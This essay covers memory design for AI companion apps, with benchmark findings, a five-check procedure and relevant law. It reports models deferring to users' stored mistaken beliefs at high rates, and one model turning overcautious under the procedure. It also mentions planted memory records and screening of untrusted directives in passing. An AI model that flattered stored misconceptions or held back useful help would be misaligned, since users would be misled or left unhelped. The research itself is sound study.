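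Code can't decide whether "Ana likes blunt answers" should apply to bad news from the hospital, because that depends on what she means. Only a model or a person can judge that, and a model will sometimes get it wrong. A sensible design lets the model judge tone and relevance, and uses code wherever a wrong judgment could lead the system to spend money, contact someone or make a record permanent.

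### What the user asked for

The obvious objection is that a companion that can't keep instructions can't honour its user's wishes. People ask companions to use a certain name, avoid a painful subject or stop offering solutions when they only want to talk. Someone who has to repeat "please don't ask about the baby" every evening would be right to feel the companion had failed them.

This is a strong objection to banning standing instructions, but most of the restrictions don't require a ban. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen can keep a directive if it came from a trusted source. In the sleeper study, warnings about outside text had almost no effect on direct requests to save something. Both suggest a companion can refuse a stranger's instructions while keeping Ana's.

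Ana's own instructions still need limits, because she can change her mind or forget what she asked for. Instructions that let a companion do more need stricter limits than those that reduce what it does. If it wrongly believes that Ana wants gentler answers, its answers will be too gentle, but if it wrongly believes that she has approved all future orders, she loses money. A companion can respect Ana and still ask her before paying, and it should confirm instructions of this kind each time it acts on them.

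"Never mention her sister" is hard to place in either group because it looks harmless, since it limits what the companion does, but could keep a false record hidden for years. The companion could store the instruction in Ana's own words with the date, show it in her settings, and follow it until she brings up her sister. If nobody can trace the instruction to Ana, the companion should ask her about it once, even though asking means mentioning her sister.

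## What a companion should and should not remember

To honour Ana's request never to mention her sister, a companion has to remember the request, so it has to store something it shouldn't say. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes permission to keep a fact from permission to use it in a particular situation and permission to mention it.

Suppose Ana once told her companion that she has panic attacks on crowded trains, and she now asks how to get to a concert. The companion could ignore the record and suggest the fastest train. It could suggest a slower, quieter line without saying why. Or it could suggest the quieter line and say that it chose it because of her panic attacks.

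People often like a companion to use a memory without mentioning it. One user told Guo and colleagues in an interview about a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture without saying he remembered it. But a false memory is harder to catch when the companion doesn't mention it. If Ana never had panic attacks, a companion that didn't explain its choice might send her on slow trains for months, whereas an explanation would let her correct it. A companion therefore has more reason to mention a memory when the record is uncertain or acting on it would have a downside for the user.

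These would be reasonable defaults for five kinds of record:

| Record | Keep it? | Use it? | Mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health detail | If Ana asks for this or confirms it | When it changes the advice | When she needs the reason for the advice |
| A fact about someone else | Only what helps Ana, as her account | When she wants help involving that person | To Ana only |
| A corrected fact | The new version, with the old one marked as replaced | The new version | The old version only if she asks what changed |
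| A closed topic | Her request to leave it closed | Only as far as she has agreed | Not until she reopens it |
| The model's own guess | No, or briefly and with a label | To decide what to ask | As a question |

Forgetting a health detail such as an allergy could be dangerous, but bringing one up again is also risky. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another interviewee wanted companions to remember temporary moods for a week at most.

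Facts about other people raise a different problem, because Ana's sister never agreed to be in the store and can't see what it holds about her. A model can also attach a fact to the wrong person. One interviewee's assistant put their academic details into material about somebody else.

Corrections can get lost when a system saves short extracts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Models agreed with the misconceptions up to 40% more often when they used a memory system than when they had the conversation itself. This seemed to happen mainly because the systems saved what the user believed and dropped the context that corrected it. A companion should therefore save the correction in the same record as the claim.

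Topics that a user has asked a companion not to raise are the hardest to handle. Suppose Ana stopped drinking two years ago and asked her companion never to bring it up, and she now wants ideas for a birthday evening. A companion that used this memory without mentioning it would leave out cocktail bars. Guo and colleagues argue that a ban on raising a topic does not give permission to use it covertly, but Ana may well want the companion to do so. When she first asks it not to bring up her drinking, the companion could ask whether it should still take her sobriety into account.

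### When a true memory spoils the answer

A record can be accurate and still make a reply worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this. (Pulipaka is also the first author of the sleeper study, which is a separate paper.) Each test put 4 to 16 memories about an invented user in the model's instructions and then asked a question.

In 200 cases, some of the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question, and a judge model checked whether they affected the answer. Another 200 cases paired a question that called for an objective answer with a memory of the user's opinions or self-image. In the last 100, a good answer required a memory. The table shows how often some of the models failed.

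| Model | Let an unrelated memory into the answer | Deferred to the user's stored beliefs | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Leakage was worst when the memory was about education and the question was about health, averaging at least 61%. For example, when Ana asks about a rash, a companion might mention a nursing course she dropped out of. GPT-4o seldom used irrelevant memories, but it also missed more than half of the useful ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite problem. Across the 18 models, how well a model used relevant memories was only weakly related to how well it left out irrelevant ones.

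These rates are too high to apply to everyday conversation, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that would make models fail. They also asked for three answers per case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was bad, so a model that failed 53% of the cases could have given bad answers 18% to 53% of the time. Memories still caused many of the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, and turning memory off substantially reduced deference to the user.

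*OP-Bench* found a similar effect with 1,700 test cases about 20 users. Adding a memory system lowered a model's score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop was inevitable, since a model with no memory can't mention the user's past at the wrong moment. The questions containing a factual mistake are a fairer test. GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 81 out of 100 for resisting these mistakes, but only 38 to 44 with the four memory systems.

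The same paper suggests two causes. The memory systems returned records even when none were relevant, and the models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Better recall did not prevent the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, the MEMOS system answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval, but it scored lower than simple retrieval on using memories appropriately.

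Filtering out false and irrelevant memories would not fully solve the problem either. *Memadapter* (2026) selected cases where every retrieved memory was accurate and highly relevant, drawing on three benchmarks, including PersistBench. Answer accuracy fell from 96.0% without the memories to 77.3% with them, and whenever a right answer turned wrong, the new answer followed the memory. The benchmarks were designed to expose such mistakes, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

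Showing the model fewer memories helps, but it also makes the model miss more of the helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a similarity search that admitted only memories above a minimum score. As they raised the minimum from 0 to 0.6, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and deference from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so at that setting the companion would have been close to having no memory. Asking a second model to choose the memories had smaller effects. It cut leakage to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected deference.

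### How often people need the past

How much old material a companion should show its model depends on how often replies need it. Most benchmarks can't measure this, because their conversations are written around the facts being tested. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten people's real conversations with an AI companion. The conversations lasted 36 to 120 days and contained 27,218 messages. Language models labelled which earlier material each reply needed, and people audited the labels.

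In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, 40 (3.4%) needed something from outside the current thread. Excluding references to something still visible on the screen, the figure was 1.3%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the checking process could reject a supposed need for old material but could not add one that had been missed.

When a message did depend on earlier conversation, the furthest item it depended on was a median of 2,157 messages back, and the nearest was a median of 450 back. The heaviest user and the companion together exchanged about 110 messages a day, so 2,157 messages would cover about 20 days. For a light user, that many messages could be several times the whole history with the companion.

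These findings support giving the model only a few of its stored memories. When the models had no earlier messages, they never brought up a past that the user's message didn't call for. When they had ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the question, they brought up the past in 60.8% of the cases that didn't need it. Labeling the same ten messages "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns from the chat raised their use by 10 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the reply needed them.

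The same findings are a reason not to delete records just because they are old. A companion that kept only the last 2,000 messages would lack something it needed in at least half of the cases that depended on the past. For replies that relied on old material, supplying the right records instead of the last three messages raised the average score by 0.455 on a 0-to-2 scale. Ana's companion could keep a record of a holiday with her sister for years and leave it out of nearly every conversation.

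A companion can't easily tell when it needs to search past conversations. Behnam and colleagues tried a detector that read the user's message and the three before it. It caught 6 of the 40 messages that depended on past conversations and raised 40 false alarms. Searching every time wasn't a good substitute, because replies based on ten messages found by keyword search scored lower than replies based on the ten most recent messages.

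The study also gives a reason to be stricter with guesses than with facts. Three AI systems read each person's full history and described how that person thinks, feels and decides. They recovered most of what the researchers' own description contained, but for every 100 entries they got right, they added about 70 to 80 others. Repeated runs by the same system mostly agreed, so a companion can't remove unsupported guesses by repeating the process and keeping what recurs.

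Ten people using one app are a small sample, and two of them sent or received 73% of the messages. Three of the ten had no message that needed older material. The 3.4% could easily differ on another service, but it would have to be many times higher to justify loading every memory into every conversation.

### Five checks before a memory comes up

Guo and colleagues designed a procedure called Reconsider to help a companion decide whether a memory belongs in its next reply. They first interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. Several complaints were about accurate memories raised at the wrong time. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to comfort the user because it remembered their fear of thunder. Another companion remembered that its user avoided cold drinks and repeated the advice to avoid them just after the user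 had asked for something iced.

Reconsider is a set of instructions that the model follows while it writes the reply. For each memory, it asks five questions:

1. Whose information is this, and does it still hold?
2. Does the user permit this use now?
3. Would the reply be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to bring it in at this moment?
5. Does the memory support the conclusion, or would the model be stretching it?

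A strong result on one check doesn't make up for failing another. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. The question must be easy to decline and must not reveal what the memory contains. "Shall I take your sister's illness into account?" would fail if Ana had closed that topic, because the question itself raises it.

The researchers wrote 80 scenarios based on the eight interviews and ran them on five models, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules. In one scenario, a user who had lost sleep over an exam wanted to celebrate afterwards. With the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought both back into the conversation. With Reconsider, it said the recent tension could ease and suggested a meal or a film.

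Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of replies with the source of each reply hidden. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and the brief rules in 21.3%, a net preference of 15 percentage points. Fable 5.1's net preference for Reconsider was 23 points. No users judged the replies, and the two judges chose the same side in only 67.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. The gains were clear for DeepSeek and Gemini, but the results for GPT and Claude were too uncertain to show a benefit.

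Much of the gain may have come from general advice about conversation, which the full instructions also contain. In a follow-up test on DeepSeek and Claude, the researchers removed only the parts about memory. The full version was ahead of this shortened one by just 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other. On DeepSeek alone, the lead was 10.0 and 8.8 points, compared with 41.2 and 35.0 in the main test.

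Reconsider can also make a companion too cautious. One user had been worried about a late team project and a lease renewal, and said "that thing" was affecting their sleep. With the brief rules, Grok named both worries and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't tell and left the user to explain, although the instructions allow a model to name the likely candidates. Both judges preferred the reply that used the memories.

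The five checks are also only instructions to the model. A memory the model should ignore remains in its context window and can still affect the reply. Guo and colleagues point out that to enforce a firm ban, a system would need a separate step that removes the memory before the model starts writing.

### What people lose when a companion forgets

Users have good reasons to want a companion that remembers more. The interviewees who complained about badly timed memories also valued continuity. One said that a character who remembered things without being prompted felt like a real person, and another liked being asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet. A companion that avoided every memory that might be unwelcome would also lose moments like these.

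Losing the entire chat history can be painful for users. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. One user wrote that a chat had glitched after a deep conversation and deleted almost everything: "He has no memory left." The researchers report that users consistently reacted to such failures as people usually do to losing a relationship. About a sixth of the posts dealt with model updates and loss.

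Popular posts in a community of enthusiasts show how much harm a careless deletion could cause, though not how common this distress is. Rolling back a companion's whole memory store because of one planted record might remove the falsehood but leave the user feeling that they had lost their partner.

Letting users inspect, correct and delete individual records avoids this, and several interviewees wanted it. One wanted to mark records as outdated or incorrect, and two others discussed changing or deleting stored records. Another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Guo and colleagues note that these two kinds of control are compatible, since the first governs what the companion stores and the second governs how it uses it.

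Inspection works only if the list is readable and complete, unlike the one Lita's users had. A useful list would show each record's source and date, and separate Ana's own statements from the model's conclusions. It would also show when the companion last used a record, so that she could trace an odd suggestion to the record behind it.

A deleted or faded memory can remain in storage after a companion stops using it. Leon, an assistant in the study by Feng and colleagues, marks a record as deleted but permanently removes it only after a retention period. Ombre Brain, a memory component, lets memories fade according to a formula and moves the faded ones to an archive. It preserves memories that are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, so a record of a painful evening might outlast one of a pleasant evening that Ana would rather keep.

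Hiding a record may be enough if Ana only wants her companion to stop bringing it up, but it doesn't keep the information from the company or from anyone who breaks into its database. An app could offer "don't use this" and "erase this" as separate buttons, and show the date by which an erased record will be gone from backups. The erase button should also find summaries and later records that repeat the claim.

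Company promises about sensitive facts can be narrower than users might assume. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser has an exception for sensitive websites that protects some of what Ana reads, but not a diagnosis she types to her companion.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law on 13 October 2025. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, calls it the first comprehensive state law specifically for companion chatbots and lists three key duties. Operators must tell users they are talking to a chatbot, have procedures to prevent harmful content such as material about suicide or self-harm, and report to the state every year. None of these governs what a companion may remember or requires its records to be true.

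China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). In *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Digital Policy Alert classes the rules partly as data protection regulation and says providers must sign service agreements with users and collect details such as their age and guardian.

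An earlier draft of China's rules covered stored conversations. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* says the draft would have required providers to encrypt conversation data, control access to it, get explicit permission before sharing it and offer a way to delete data. Guardians could also have asked for a child's past conversations to be removed. Only the final text is binding, and it may differ from the draft on these points. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the final rules are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

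The draft duties cover who can see a conversation and how long it is kept. They would help a parent delete the chat in which a fifteen-year-old claimed to be nineteen, but would not by themselves require a provider to check whether the stored age was true.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the personal data that companions handle. It gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and in many cases erased. It also gives special protection to health data, but a company can process such data with the user's explicit consent, which was the basis Behnam and colleagues relied on for their conversations.

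However, consent may be weak protection in a companion. The law clinic DIGILAW Clinique at SciencesPo and the European consumer organisation BEUC question how well it works when vulnerable users share intimate details with a system that feels like a partner. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for more basic failures: not identifying a legal basis for processing data, an inadequate privacy policy and insufficient age checks.

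The right to correction could in principle help Ana's sister as well as Ana, because a record of a quarrel is also data about the sister. But she would have to know the record existed, and only Ana can open the private store where it is kept.
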